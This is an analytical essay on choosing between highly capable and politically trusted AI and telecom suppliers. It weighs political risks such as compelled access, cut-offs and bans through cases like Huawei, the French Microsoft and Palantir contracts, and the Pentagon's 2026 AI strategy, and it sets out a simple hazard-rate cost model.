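# Choosing between capable and politically trusted AI suppliers when time is short

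## The choice, its terms and a worked example

Governments and large firms that buy artificial intelligence consider how good a supplier's system is and how soon it will run. They also consider whether the system could be turned against its users or taken away for political reasons. These considerations can favour different suppliers. For example, an agency might need to choose a supplier now for AI to analyse its case files. One supplier can have an excellent system running next month, but the agency distrusts the government that supplier answers to. Another supplier, which the agency trusts, offers a weaker system and needs most of a year to install it.

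France made almost exactly this choice for a platform, created in 2019, that gives researchers access to health data, partly for work on AI. The health ministry needed a company to host the data. It could get Microsoft's cloud service immediately through the state's central purchasing body. According to documents summarised in the French Senate committee of inquiry's report, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, a French host also seemed to meet the security requirements, but it cost more and needed five to eight months longer. The ministry chose Microsoft. It maintained that only Microsoft met every technical requirement, while politicians who gave evidence said the ministry had simply made a trade-off to save time. The committee, which wanted public purchasing to favour European suppliers, thought the decision was a clear error because American law can be used to obtain data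 that an American company holds.

For that ministry, Microsoft was a politically risky supplier, meaning that a government or the company itself might, for political reasons, spy through its service or sabotage, withdraw, restrict or ban it. The French host was the trusted alternative, the supplier a buyer would use if only political risk mattered. The capability gap is how far the trusted alternative lags, in performance or in months. Here it was five to eight months.

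### Five channels of political risk

Political trouble can reach a buyer in five ways.

- Compelled access: a government uses its legal or practical power to make the supplier hand over data or alter its product.
- Sabotage: someone uses a hidden flaw or a privileged connection to make the system fail or mislead its users.
- Cut-off: the buyer suddenly loses the service because a government or the supplier withdraws it.
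- Usage restriction: the supplier limits what the buyer may do with the system.
- Ban: the buyer's own government forbids the supplier, whatever the buyer thinks of it.

The British government worked through several of these in the argument over Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment. *The Security of 5G*, written evidence that two ministries, DCMS and the Ministry of Defence, sent to Parliament in April 2020, includes a technical annex by the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's cyber defence agency. The agency explained that successive governments had planned on the assumption that the Chinese state could fully compel any company based in China. It had seen no specific evidence of a planted "backdoor" in Britain. It also pointed out that sabotage does not need a disloyal supplier, because a rogue employee can plant a flaw, and so can an outsider who breaks into the supplier's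 network, as happened to the American firm Juniper.

Officials called Huawei a high-risk vendor, the British term for a telecom supplier that poses greater security risk. The criteria include the vendor's share of the network, the quality of its engineering, the security laws of its home country, its ties to the state there, and that state's ability to launch cyberattacks on Britain. Most of these are matters of degree. The agency insisted that there is "no binary division between 'trusted' and 'untrusted' vendors", and it had seen attackers enter telecom networks through bad design, without help from any supplier. A trusted alternative carries less political risk but may be no better built.

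American suppliers can be subject to the same power. PPC Land reported that on 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, conceded under oath to French senators that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would stay out of American hands. His answer shows what the law might force the company to do, not that any such transfer took place.

A supplier can cut off a customer without ever spying on it. The British agency worried that a country could come to depend on one vendor, and that a hostile state might then order that vendor to pull out against its own commercial interest. Allies can also force a cut-off. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to switch off its two strongest models worldwide. *French spy service drops Palantir in favour of French company, says Lecornu* (Molle, 2026) quotes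 Sébastien Lecornu, the French prime minister, referring that month to partners "capable of turning off the tap".

When a supplier restricts how its AI may be used, the supplier is the unreliable party, and the buyer may be its own government, as in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The Secretary of War had already demanded models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" in the US Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum of 9 January. He also gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

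A supplier may be banned even if it has done nothing wrong and its system works perfectly. By April 2020 the United States and Australia had banned Huawei from their telecom networks, while Britain still planned to let it supply up to 35 per cent of the outer part of British networks. In American defence purchasing, a ban may take the form of a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that bars a supplier from some or all defence work.

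Bans also limit the use of open-weight models, which seem to be the simplest protection against a cut-off. A buyer can download such a model's parameters and run it without its maker, and nobody can withdraw a copy on the buyer's own machines. But in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn in *Sovereign by necessity* that a buyer outside the US and China may then find its main system and its fallback under the same jurisdiction.

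The risk a supplier poses therefore depends on who is buying. An American company may be a safe choice for an agency in Washington and a worrying one for a ministry in Paris or The Hague, even though the software is the same. According to figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from those two countries. Buyers elsewhere have to import the most capable models.

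European public buyers have started to address this concern in their tenders. IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, describes contracts worth up to €180m over six years that the European Commission awarded to four European-led groups in April 2026. The separation from US suppliers is incomplete, because one participant, S3NS, is a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French firm Thales.

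### Where the hurry comes from

Most of this choice would be easy if buyers could wait, but the quickest option also tends to leave them exposed to the supplier. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, explains that the fastest way to get a language model is to call it over the internet. Because the model runs on the provider's machines, the buyer needs almost no hardware, but its data leave its own network and it relies on the provider for security and for keeping the service running.

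Rivals create one kind of pressure. The American memorandum describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and tells commanders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding systems with "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between what a system does and what its makers and users intend). The Secretary gave no estimate of either risk, but the reasoning is sound where an opponent really is fielding the same technology, because the buyer cannot later recover what it loses in a month's delay.

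Emergencies work in a similar way. After the attacks of 13 November 2015, France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, had far more data than it could analyse. In 2016 it signed a contract with Palantir, an American data-analysis company that started with CIA backing. The DGSI told the news agency AFP that it had first consulted widely, including with French providers (AFP, carried by Malay Mail, 2025).

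Buyers set other deadlines themselves. The Secretary of War gave seven flagship projects six months to produce a first demonstration. Budgets that expire at the end of the financial year also create deadlines for agencies without such projects. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending*, found that US federal spending on purchases in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Expiry seems to be the cause, because an earlier version of the paper (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) reported no such spike in IT spending at the one agency allowed to carry unspent IT money into the next year. A single agency is weak evidence, though.

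The memorandum orders officials to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes that a primary criterion for future purchases. A supplier that needs eight months to install anything fails that test regardless of its politics. But fast progress also helps buyers who can wait. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a trusted supplier can often offer next year what the leader offers today. That is enough for an agency that sorts forms, because the work needs a fixed level of skill. An agency that defends networks against attackers who use the newest tools may find that the trusted supplier never catches up with what it needs.

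These pressures deserve different weights. When a rival is making progress or there is an emergency, delay harms the public. When a budget is about to expire, delay harms the agency, which loses the money, but the treasury keeps it. A buyer who treats both kinds of pressure alike will give up too much for speed.

### A simple model

Simple arithmetic can weigh the risky supplier's extra value against its political risk. Let *a* be the extra value per month that the buyer gets from the risky supplier compared with the trusted alternative, and *T* the number of months the buyer gets it. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance that a damaging political event happens in a given month if it has not happened yet. Trusted suppliers fail too, so *h* should count only the additional danger. If the event happens, the buyer suffers damage *L* and incurs an exit cost *S*, which is all the money, time,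 retraining and lost performance involved in moving to another supplier.

The gain from choosing the risky supplier is

*a* × *T*

and the expected loss is

[1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*] × (*L* + *S*).

The term in square brackets is the chance of at least one event in *T* months. The chance of no event is 1 − *h* in one month and, if the hazard stays constant, (1 − *h*)ᵀ over *T* months. Subtracting the *T*-month chance from 1 gives the term in brackets.

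Suppose the better system is worth an extra £1m a month for 36 months, and the hazard rate is 0.5 per cent a month. The gain is £36m, and the chance of an event within the three years is about 16.5 per cent. If damage and exit cost together (*L* + *S*) come to £60m, the expected loss is £9.9m and the risky supplier is clearly the better choice. If they come to £300m, the expected loss is £49.5m, which exceeds the gain. The gain and the expected loss are equal when *L* + *S* is about £218m.

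That balance point depends heavily on the hazard rate, as the table shows for the same £1m a month over 36 months. The last column includes a correction that the simple model omits.

| Monthly hazard rate | Chance of an event in 36 months | Break-even *L* + *S* | Break-even if the gains stop at the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.5% | £1,018m | £1,000m |
| 0.5% | 16.5% | £218m | £200m |
| 1% | 30.4% | £119m | £100m |
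| 2% | 51.7% | £70m | £50m |

The model counts all 36 months of gains even if the service disappears in month five. If we correct for this, the buyer in the example can expect about 33 months of use, worth £33m, and the break-even falls to £200m. The corrected break-even is *a* divided by *h*, so it does not depend on *T*. This makes the buyer's question easier, because they can check whether the extra value this month is larger than the hazard rate times the loss. In the example, that means comparing £1m with half a per cent of the cost of an event.

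The length of the commitment also matters because the risk can outlast the advantage. The model assumes that both last equally long, but the French health platform shows how that assumption can fail. Microsoft was to host the platform for two years. Six years after its launch, the Senate committee found, a move to a host beyond the reach of American law still seemed distant, although the advantage over the French option had been only five to eight months. On that timetable, the example's £1m a month for eight months gives a gain of £8m, against 72 months of risk at 0.5 per cent a month. The chance of an event is about 30 per cent, so even a modest £60m loss has an expected cost of £18m. The choice that was worthwhile with three years of advantage is therefore no longer worthwhile.

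A buyer stays in that position because of lock-in, where the cost of leaving ties it to a supplier it would not choose afresh. The DGSI has had similar trouble, renewing its Palantir contract in 2019, 2022 and 2025 even though French officials regularly described Palantir as a temporary fix. When Lecornu announced a French replacement in June 2026, his office expected the changeover to take one to three years, according to SOFX.

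The channels also enter the sum differently. Secret compelled access may do large damage but add no exit cost, because the buyer never learns of it and so never leaves. A ban may do no damage beyond the cost of moving, which generous notice reduces. A usage restriction that the buyer knows about before signing is better treated as lowering *a* from the first day than as a hazard, because a system that is not allowed to do part of the work is worth less.

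Expected loss also counts a 16.5 per cent chance of losing £300m as equal to a certain loss of £49.5m. That may be fair for a large treasury, but not for a hospital or a small firm that could not survive losing £300m. This is the difficulty with tail risk, the risk of a loss that is unlikely but very large.

Three views compete on what a buyer in this position should do, and each has its quarrel with a different number.

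Those who would buy the most capable system now dispute the value of *a*. They argue that buyers underestimate the loss from waiting, particularly when a rival does not wait. The Secretary of War makes this argument bluntly in the memorandum. If the better system is worth £2m a month instead of £1m, the break-even in the simple model doubles to £436m, and the purchase that failed at £300m becomes worthwhile.

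Those who would exclude suppliers they cannot trust dispute the estimate of *L*. They argue that a hostile state that controls a supplier would choose when to act, so *L* should reflect the damage from losing a network during a war or having years of secrets read. For the same reason, calm years are a poor guide to *h*. With a loss of £1bn, the expected cost in the example is £165m, and the risky system would have to be worth an extra £4.6m a month to justify choosing it.

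Those who would use several suppliers, or build at home, dispute *S*. They think the buyer can reduce the exit cost in advance by keeping a second supplier qualified and ready to take over. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model on domestic machines and regular tests of the switch, so that a withdrawal would weaken a service without ending it. Lu and colleagues describe a slower version, in which a government buys first for speed and meanwhile invests in the skills and hardware to build later. Keeping a second supplier ready costs money, though. Suppose the £300m consists of £100m of damage and £200m of exit cost, and a second supplier on standby at £0.2m a month cuts the exit cost to £50m. The gain drops to £28.8m and the expected loss to £24.8m, so the risky supplier, previously much the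 worse choice, becomes slightly the better one. If the standby costs £0.4m a month, the risky supplier is again the worse choice.

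## The case for buying the most capable system now

Some buyers think a supplier's performance should matter more than its politics. They would immediately start using the system that works best, or does the job for the least money, and deal with political trouble if it comes. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, takes this view of military AI in his January 2026 memorandum, and American technology firms act on it when they build products on Chinese models.

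### The Pentagon's rules for speed

Hegseth argues that commercial AI improves too fast for ordinary military purchasing to keep up. "The Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old", he writes in the US Department of War memorandum. He also says America leads in computing power, model-building, private capital and data from two decades of military operations, and that rivals cannot copy that data. On this view, forces that use last year's models waste that lead.

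Hegseth's 30-day rule for fielding new models will be a primary criterion in future purchases. Taken literally, the rule rewards prompt delivery even of a mediocre model, but Hegseth also wants the "latest and greatest", and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. The law firm Holland & Knight expects competitions to depend on how often a supplier updates its models and how they perform in use. Its briefing for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, predicts that speed will matter as much as a company's past record.

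Hegseth then turns to what he calls blockers, including rules on data sharing, security authorisations, testing, certification and contracting. He tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The under secretary for research and engineering must set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that is not in a statute and send other obstacles up for immediate resolution. The board could apparently waive a supplier check that existed only as department policy, but it could not lift a ban passed by Congress. An official who refuses a request for data from the department's AI office has seven days to justify the refusal, so the burden of making the case has moved from those who want to move fast to those who want to slow down.

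Hegseth says the department "must accept" that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment, but he does not argue the point at length. Emil Michael, the under secretary, similarly said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which followed the memorandum, Secretary Troy Meink calls on every leader "to dismantle barriers".

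Hegseth wants experiments with "America's leading AI models", so he is not arguing for buying from China. The political risk that worries him is a supplier that limits military use, and he addresses it with the "any lawful use" clause. He also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion, so capability and speed are not his only tests. But his reasoning about delay applies to any buyer. If the best system comes from a supplier the buyer distrusts, waiting for an alternative is just as harmful.

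The same memorandum also makes suppliers easier to replace. Hegseth orders programme managers to insist on modular systems that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity". Suppliers must document the connections between parts well enough for another company to fit its own part without the main contractor's help. He wants this so that each new model can quickly replace the last, but it also lets the department drop a supplier it has fallen out with, which lowers the exit cost *S* in the simple model. According to Holland & Knight, a companion memorandum requires each group of purchasing programmes to set aside funds, starting with the 2028 budget, for upgrades that include swapping components.

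The two halves of the policy could clash. Modular connections take time to build, and the Barrier Removal Board exists to waive requirements that slow programmes down. Hegseth does not exempt his modularity rule from these waivers, so a programme in a hurry might ask to skip the connections that would later let it change suppliers.

### Firms that build on Chinese models

The commercial case is mostly about cost. Lindy, a San Francisco company with about 25 staff, makes AI assistants that manage email and calendars. It used to run on Anthropic's best models, which cost it more than its payroll. In June 2026 its founder, Flo Crivello, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model. "It was just 10x cheaper", he said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. Lindy reported that requests succeeded as often as before but took slightly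 longer, according to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made two Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, the default for all its engineers. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said AI spending had fallen by nearly half while use kept growing. Switching models accounts for only part of the drop. According to 高, in *美国科技企业悄然转向中国AI模型，Coinbase带头用上GLM与Kimi*, Coinbase also began sending each task to the cheapest suitable model and reusing stored results. Engineers can still choose a leading model for complex planning.

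Other firms adapt a Chinese model to one line of work. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes two cases from August. Thomson Reuters built a model on Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, which Claude had done before. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained its own model on top of Kimi K3 and reported that it beat the leading American systems on complex legal tasks. If Harvey is right, a cheaper model that a firm can retrain may also be the more capable choice for a narrow job.

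Estimates of how many firms do this vary widely depending on what they count. Between 2 and 8 November 2026, Chinese models handled 55 per cent of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a platform where developers can reach hundreds of models, 凤凰网科技 reported. That is down from more than 60 per cent in the summer (Minevich, 2026, *The AI 'death zone' is here*). But OpenRouter is a single channel, and its figures measure the volume of text, not spending or the number of firms.

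In September, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of about 400 American business decision-makers who together control more than $4bn of AI spending. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper account of the results, Chinese models took 89 per cent of American firms' spending on open models, and Kimi alone took 61 per cent. However, Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts open models at only 4 per cent of AI spending, although they do 19 per cent of the work by volume. Chinese models therefore received about 3.6 per cent of total AI spending. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which competes with these models, so it has an interest in a low figure for their share.

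Payment records also suggest that few firms have switched. Ramp, a company that helps businesses manage their spending, tracks which customers pay for platforms offering open and Chinese models. Economist Ara Kharazian wrote in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that 6.4 per cent of firms that spend on AI did so in August, up from 4.5 per cent in January. The measure is rough because it includes firms that use the platforms only for American models and probably misses firms that download a model and run it themselves.

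Most of these firms did not have to choose between suppliers. In June, 96.4 per cent of the firms using such platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Their median AI spending was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of a typical firm that buys AI. Their experience shows that a politically risky supplier can be a cheap addition, but it is less relevant to a ministry that can install only one system.

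Firms give several reasons for the choice:

- Price comes up most. Open models cost American firms an average of $0.13 per million tokens (the short pieces of text by which suppliers charge), against $0.70 for closed ones, according to 岳. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, compared using a leading model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).
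- Control matters to firms that want to train a model further for their own work. So far they are a minority. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), another account of Menlo's report, puts them at 10 per cent of AI developers, and nine in ten of those depend on outside partners to do it.
- Privacy improves if the model runs on the firm's own machines. Coinbase said it had downloaded the models to its own servers, so that neither code nor questions go to China, as 观察者网 reported in June. Other firms pay American hosting companies to run the models.
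- Some firms distrust the American labs as competitors. An executive at the software company SmartBear told Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that an open model avoids the risk of a lab launching a rival product.

American suppliers can be politically unreliable too. The June export order kept Anthropic's models offline for more than two weeks, and at about that time Z.ai, the Chinese maker of GLM, released its new model (Chan and O'Brien, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, 2026). A Chinese model may be the one that nobody can switch off, if the firm runs its own copy. Two political risks remain: the model could contain hidden behaviour that the firm cannot find, and the firm's own government could ban it.

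The cheaper model is not always the better buy. Jon Gordner, who runs a young software company called Comment.io, stayed with the American labs. He told NPR that saving a few dollars was not worth two or three extra weeks of fixing a weaker model's mistakes. He and Crivello bought from different countries, but both chose based on how well the models did the work.

### The argument step by step

The military and commercial versions share an argument:

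1. Delay has a certain cost. A buyer who waits loses the better system's extra value every month.
2. Political harm is speculative. It may never come, and nobody can say when.
3. A buyer can manage most of the harm after purchase, by running the system on its own machines, limiting what it can reach, or replacing it.
4. A buyer who lags may suffer sooner at the hands of a rival than through its supplier.

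So the buyer should take the best system now and spend some of the gain on protection.

The savings can be large enough to make this argument convincing. A firm that used a trillion tokens a month would pay $700,000 at the average price for closed models and $130,000 at the average for open ones, a saving of $570,000 a month. At a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a month, a political event would have to cost the firm $114m to outweigh that saving. The averages cover models of different quality, so the real saving would often be smaller. But a firm that can change its default model in software would be unlikely to lose $114m by switching.

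Accounting for rivals can reverse the result of the earlier example. There, the risk of a £300m political event cost £1.5m a month, more than the £1m a month that the better system was worth. Suppose the weaker system also left the buyer with an extra 0.2 per cent monthly chance of losing £300m to a rival, for example through a successful cyberattack. Waiting would then cost another £0.6m a month, or £1.6m in total. This is slightly more than the cost of the political risk, so buying the better system now becomes worthwhile.

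This step also exposes a weakness, because the damage a rival might do is as uncertain as the damage a supplier might do. Someone who dismisses political harm as speculative cannot treat defeat by a rival as certain. They need evidence that defeat is more likely or would be worse.

Evidence can test most steps in this argument. Measured capability gaps, and the bills that telecom operators and governments have paid to avoid a supplier, show what a buyer loses by waiting. The argument assumes that political harm is speculative, which can be checked against the record of cut-offs, bans and spying. Technical research can show whether inspection finds hidden flaws, and the Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026 tests whether a large buyer can swap models quickly. The claim about rivals is the hardest to check, because the decisive case would be a war between forces using different AI.

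### Costs that are easy to count

The main objection to this argument is that it looks stronger than it is, because buyers can measure predictable expenses more easily than unlikely losses. Crivello's finance chief at Lindy could see the Anthropic bill every month, but had no comparable figure for the risk that Washington bans DeepSeek. Hegseth has created the same imbalance in his department. Officials must report monthly on how fast they deploy systems, but the public text of the memorandum sets no measure of how much the department depends on a supplier or how long it would need to replace one. An official who deploys a risky system will therefore appear successful in the reports until it fails. Fortune (2026) reported similar warnings that startups cutting costs with Chinese models may be overlooking security risks.

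Supporters of buying now reply that large organisations already lean toward blocking new systems. A security reviewer who approves a bad system gets the blame, while usually nobody is blamed for the harm from blocking a good one. Hegseth does not put it in those words, but his seven-day rule and his board make sense only if he believes it. This is a fair point about a slow bureaucracy. It applies less to a small firm, where the person who chooses the model also sees the savings.

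The better reply is that a buyer doesn't need a good estimate of a rare event's probability if it can keep the loss small. Modular systems, a copy of the model on the buyer's own servers and a second model to switch to all do that, whether the chance of trouble is one in a hundred or one in ten. But they limit only the losses from having to leave a supplier. They cannot recover secrets the supplier has already passed on or undo an attack through a flaw nobody noticed, so the reply is far more persuasive for Coinbase's code reviews than for an intelligence agency's files.

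## The case for excluding suppliers that cannot be trusted

Changing supplier cannot undo every kind of harm, and the case for excluding distrusted suppliers rests on this. Before Australia settled its rules for 5G suppliers, Simeon Gilding's team at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, wrote pages of safeguards to stop a hostile state from entering the networks through an equipment maker. He wrote in The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020) that they could not find a set that worked. The team then asked what it could do if it could give orders to another country's supplier, as China's 2017 intelligence law lets Chinese agencies do. It concluded that it could do a great deal without anyone noticing, and that any victim who did notice would have spent too much to reverse the decision.

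Gilding said he was worried about the Chinese state's power to give Huawei orders, not about the company itself or the quality of its products.

### Why good behaviour proves little

Malcolm Turnbull was Australia's prime minister when it excluded Huawei. In *Preserving the Freedom of the Asia Pacific*, a speech at the British Parliament, Turnbull (2019) described a threat as capability combined with intent. He said capability can take decades to build, but intent "can change in a heartbeat". A supplier that maintains a country's networks gives its home government the capability in advance, so years of honest service show only that the government has not yet wanted to use it.

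Attacking a network through its supplier is also easy. An outsider usually has to find several unknown flaws and string them together, but a supplier's engineers log in as part of their job. The Signals Directorate, which Turnbull quoted, reasoned that an attack becomes more likely when it requires almost no resources.

Laboratory tests can't settle whether a supplier is safe to use, because the supplier can change its product with the next update. Some of the danger also lies outside the product. The Strategist's *Weighing the risks in building a 5G network* points out that a state could order an engineer to give up passwords or diagrams of the network.

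Finally, a government can gain from this power without using it, if other countries know that it could. DCMS and the Ministry of Defence accepted part of this point even while they defended a limited role for Huawei. They thought safeguards could deal with faulty equipment and backdoors, but that technical measures alone could not deal with national dependence on one vendor. The House of Commons Defence Committee reported in October 2020 that China had used covert and overt threats to keep Huawei in British 5G networks. After Britain decided to remove the company, China threatened to pull out of other parts of the economy, including nuclear power. This is good evidence that a powerful state will use the leverage it has, but weaker evidence about leverage from installed equipment, since the threat to pull out concerned investment.

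If the excluders are right, the simple model is wrong to assume the same hazard rate every month. Suppose that one month in fifty brings a crisis with the supplier's government. In a calm month, a damaging event has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening and would cost £300m. In a crisis month, the chance is 20 per cent and the cost is £1bn. The expected loss then averages about £4.3m a month, far more than the £1m a month that the better system is worth. But a buyer has nearly an even chance of going three years without a crisis. If it judged from those years, it would put the expected loss at £0.3m a month and buy the system.

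The result depends on how often crises occur. If they occur in one month out of a thousand, the expected loss is only about £0.5m a month and buying is the right choice. Neither Gilding nor Turnbull estimates the frequency, and it is hard to see how they could.

### What triggers exclusion

Australia was the first country to exclude Chinese 5G suppliers, though its guidance did not name any. In *Government provides 5G security guidance to Australian carriers*, Morrison and Fifield (2018) relied on a law, about to take effect, that obliged carriers to protect their networks from unauthorised access and let the government issue directions to them. The ministers told carriers that they might fail in this duty if they used vendors likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions" from a foreign government that conflicted with Australian law. Malcolm Turnbull, the prime minister at the time,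 later said that his government had banned Huawei and ZTE. Under this test, the government did not have to show that either company had done anything wrong.

The word "extrajudicial" seems to exclude orders that a supplier can fight in an independent court, so the test treats Chinese and American suppliers very differently. French senators who worry about American law would not get much help from it.

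The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *5G security guidance* (2025) keeps the Australian rule and says there is no list of vendors or countries. Operators must assess each vendor themselves, including whether it resells someone else's technology under its own name and where its support staff work. The guidance concedes that some exposure to foreign direction may be unavoidable because few companies make certain components.

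In section 889 of the 2019 US defence act, Congress barred federal agencies from buying systems that rely substantially on Huawei or ZTE equipment, and from contracting with firms that use such systems. The secretary of defence can add companies that he reasonably believes the Chinese government owns, controls or is connected to. Congress made a political judgement in naming the two companies, and neither its list nor the secretary's additions require proof of harm.

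*The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020* (DCMS, 2020) sets out how British ministers would class a vendor as high-risk under powers that became law in 2021. Officials considered relying on certification for these vendors but rejected it, because certification assumes that a company hands over its real source code and they assumed that a high-risk vendor might be hostile. A minister applies the criteria that officials had already used to class Huawei as high-risk. DCMS called these "intentionally a non-exhaustive list", and the minister may also consider the vendor's past behaviour or ownership. The minister can then cap the vendor's share, keep it out of certain functions or places, or ban it from whole networks. A vendor may ask to be reassessed if it changes its structure or security practices.

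Britain at first capped the role of high-risk vendors in its 5G networks, while Australia excluded them, largely because the two governments disagreed about the technology. Australian ministers expected sensitive functions to spread from the protected core of the network to its edge, which would leave no safe place for a distrusted vendor. British officials thought they could identify those functions and keep high-risk vendors away from them anywhere in the network. Britain ordered Huawei's removal from 5G only after American sanctions made the company's chip supply uncertain.

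**The European Union: from advice to law.** The EU's 2020 5G toolbox recommended restrictions on high-risk suppliers but left each country to apply them. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules, which Charalambous and Michael (2026), in *The spotlight on suppliers*, call the natural next step. As Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* and Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) describe it, the original plan would work like this:

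1. The Commission, or at least three member states, asks for an EU-wide assessment of a supply chain.
2. The Commission may designate a country whose non-technical risks to that chain are "serious and structural".
3. It may then class suppliers controlled by that country as high-risk.
4. Those suppliers lose access to EU funding, public contracts and standard-setting. Mobile operators would have to remove their components from key parts of the network within 36 months.

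The rules would reach well beyond telecoms. The Commission could ban high-risk suppliers from important uses of cloud services and semiconductors, according to Linklaters' *EU to revamp cyber legislation*, and most AI depends on both.

National governments have since weakened the plan. Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial* reported that Spain and Estonia insisted that member states help to decide which risks count. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* describes a push for more time to replace equipment. In late November 2026 the governments reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese retaliation. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026) reports that regulators will instead look at individual companies and will still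 be able to ban equipment they consider dangerous. A company's ties to its home country would presumably still count.

Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that the EU could lose influence by refusing to name adversaries. The episode partly supports the case for exclusion, since European governments already depend on China enough to hold back on a security law. But it also shows that excluding suppliers can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

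Several governments acted against DeepSeek within weeks of its chatbot becoming popular in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot that month because the company had not properly explained what it did with Italians' data. In February Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government devices as an unacceptable security risk. Neither government had to prove that the chatbot had spied on anyone. DeepSeek could correct the legal failing that Italy identified, but it could do little about Australia's security judgement.

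The argument from access applies to the chatbot because users send their questions to machines that DeepSeek controls. It applies much less to a downloaded copy of the model. A copy on an agency's own isolated servers receives no updates, so a later decision in Beijing cannot change it. The remaining, narrower danger is that the model contains behaviour hidden before its release. That danger, or some other reason, would need to justify the restrictions on open-weight models that Washington was reportedly considering in July 2026.

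### An argument that needs no proof

Huawei's defenders have always pointed out that its accusers lack proof. John Lord, who chaired its Australian business, complained that they had proved none of their claims (Lord 2018, *National Press Club Of Australia Speech*). James Sullivan, who defended Britain's original cap on Huawei in RUSI's *Huawei, Not All the Way*, agreed that no one had presented clear evidence of deliberate backdoors. China's commerce ministry made the same point about Chinese firms in general in response to the EU proposal in April 2026, according to NTD's *EU Cybersecurity Reform Marks Strategic Shift in Approach to Chinese Technology*.

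Gilding answers that a good intelligence agency would leave no evidence. A buyer who waits for proof may get it only after a network fails in a crisis. This is a strength of the argument, because a rule that required proof would never stop the attacks that matter most. But the argument also means that a clean record cannot clear a supplier, so anyone who wants to exclude a company for another reason can use the same argument.

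Applied consistently, the case for exclusion would also cover suppliers from friendly countries, because an ally's intent can change quickly too. ECIPE's *5G and National Security* compares the distrust of Chinese vendors to the distrust of American online services after the 2013 revelations about the US National Security Agency. It argues that governments will come to screen each other more than they screen companies. Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate and the American order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 fit the same pattern.

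Supporters of exclusion can reply that governments differ in how they behave. Gilding cites years of indiscriminate Chinese hacking and the Communist Party's determination to control technology companies. This reply rests on evidence, though about the state and not the supplier. I think this is the version of the argument worth defending, because it can be checked and could prove wrong. It also fits China better than most of America's allies.

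Sullivan also objects that a ban on Huawei would not keep out a capable enemy, since Russia supplies nothing to British telecom networks and has still attacked them successfully. Moreover, a product's apparent nationality is a poor guide to where its parts come from. Supporters of exclusion can accept both points, because they claim only that access through a supplier makes attacks easier. But exclusion creates its own security risk. The Defence Committee warned that without Huawei, Britain would rely on Nokia and Ericsson alone, so the failure of either would do more damage.

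### Protection and punishment

China calls the proposed European rules protectionist. At a World Trade Organization meeting in June 2026, it described the non-technical criteria as arbitrary and the measures as discriminatory, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). China has an obvious interest in the complaint, but the complaint has some basis. The law firm CMS also found, in *The CSA2*, that technical criteria are underrepresented in the proposal.

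Turnbull denied that Australia had acted to protect its industry, and his denial is believable because Australia had no 5G industry to protect. He complained in the same speech that neither Australia nor the United States, Britain, Germany or Japan had a national supplier to offer its operators. Suspicion of protectionism is more reasonable in the EU, which is home to Ericsson and Nokia. It is more reasonable still for an American ban on Chinese AI models, which would remove some of the cheapest competitors that American labs face. A government that profits from a ban may still have a good security reason for it, but it should have to provide more evidence.

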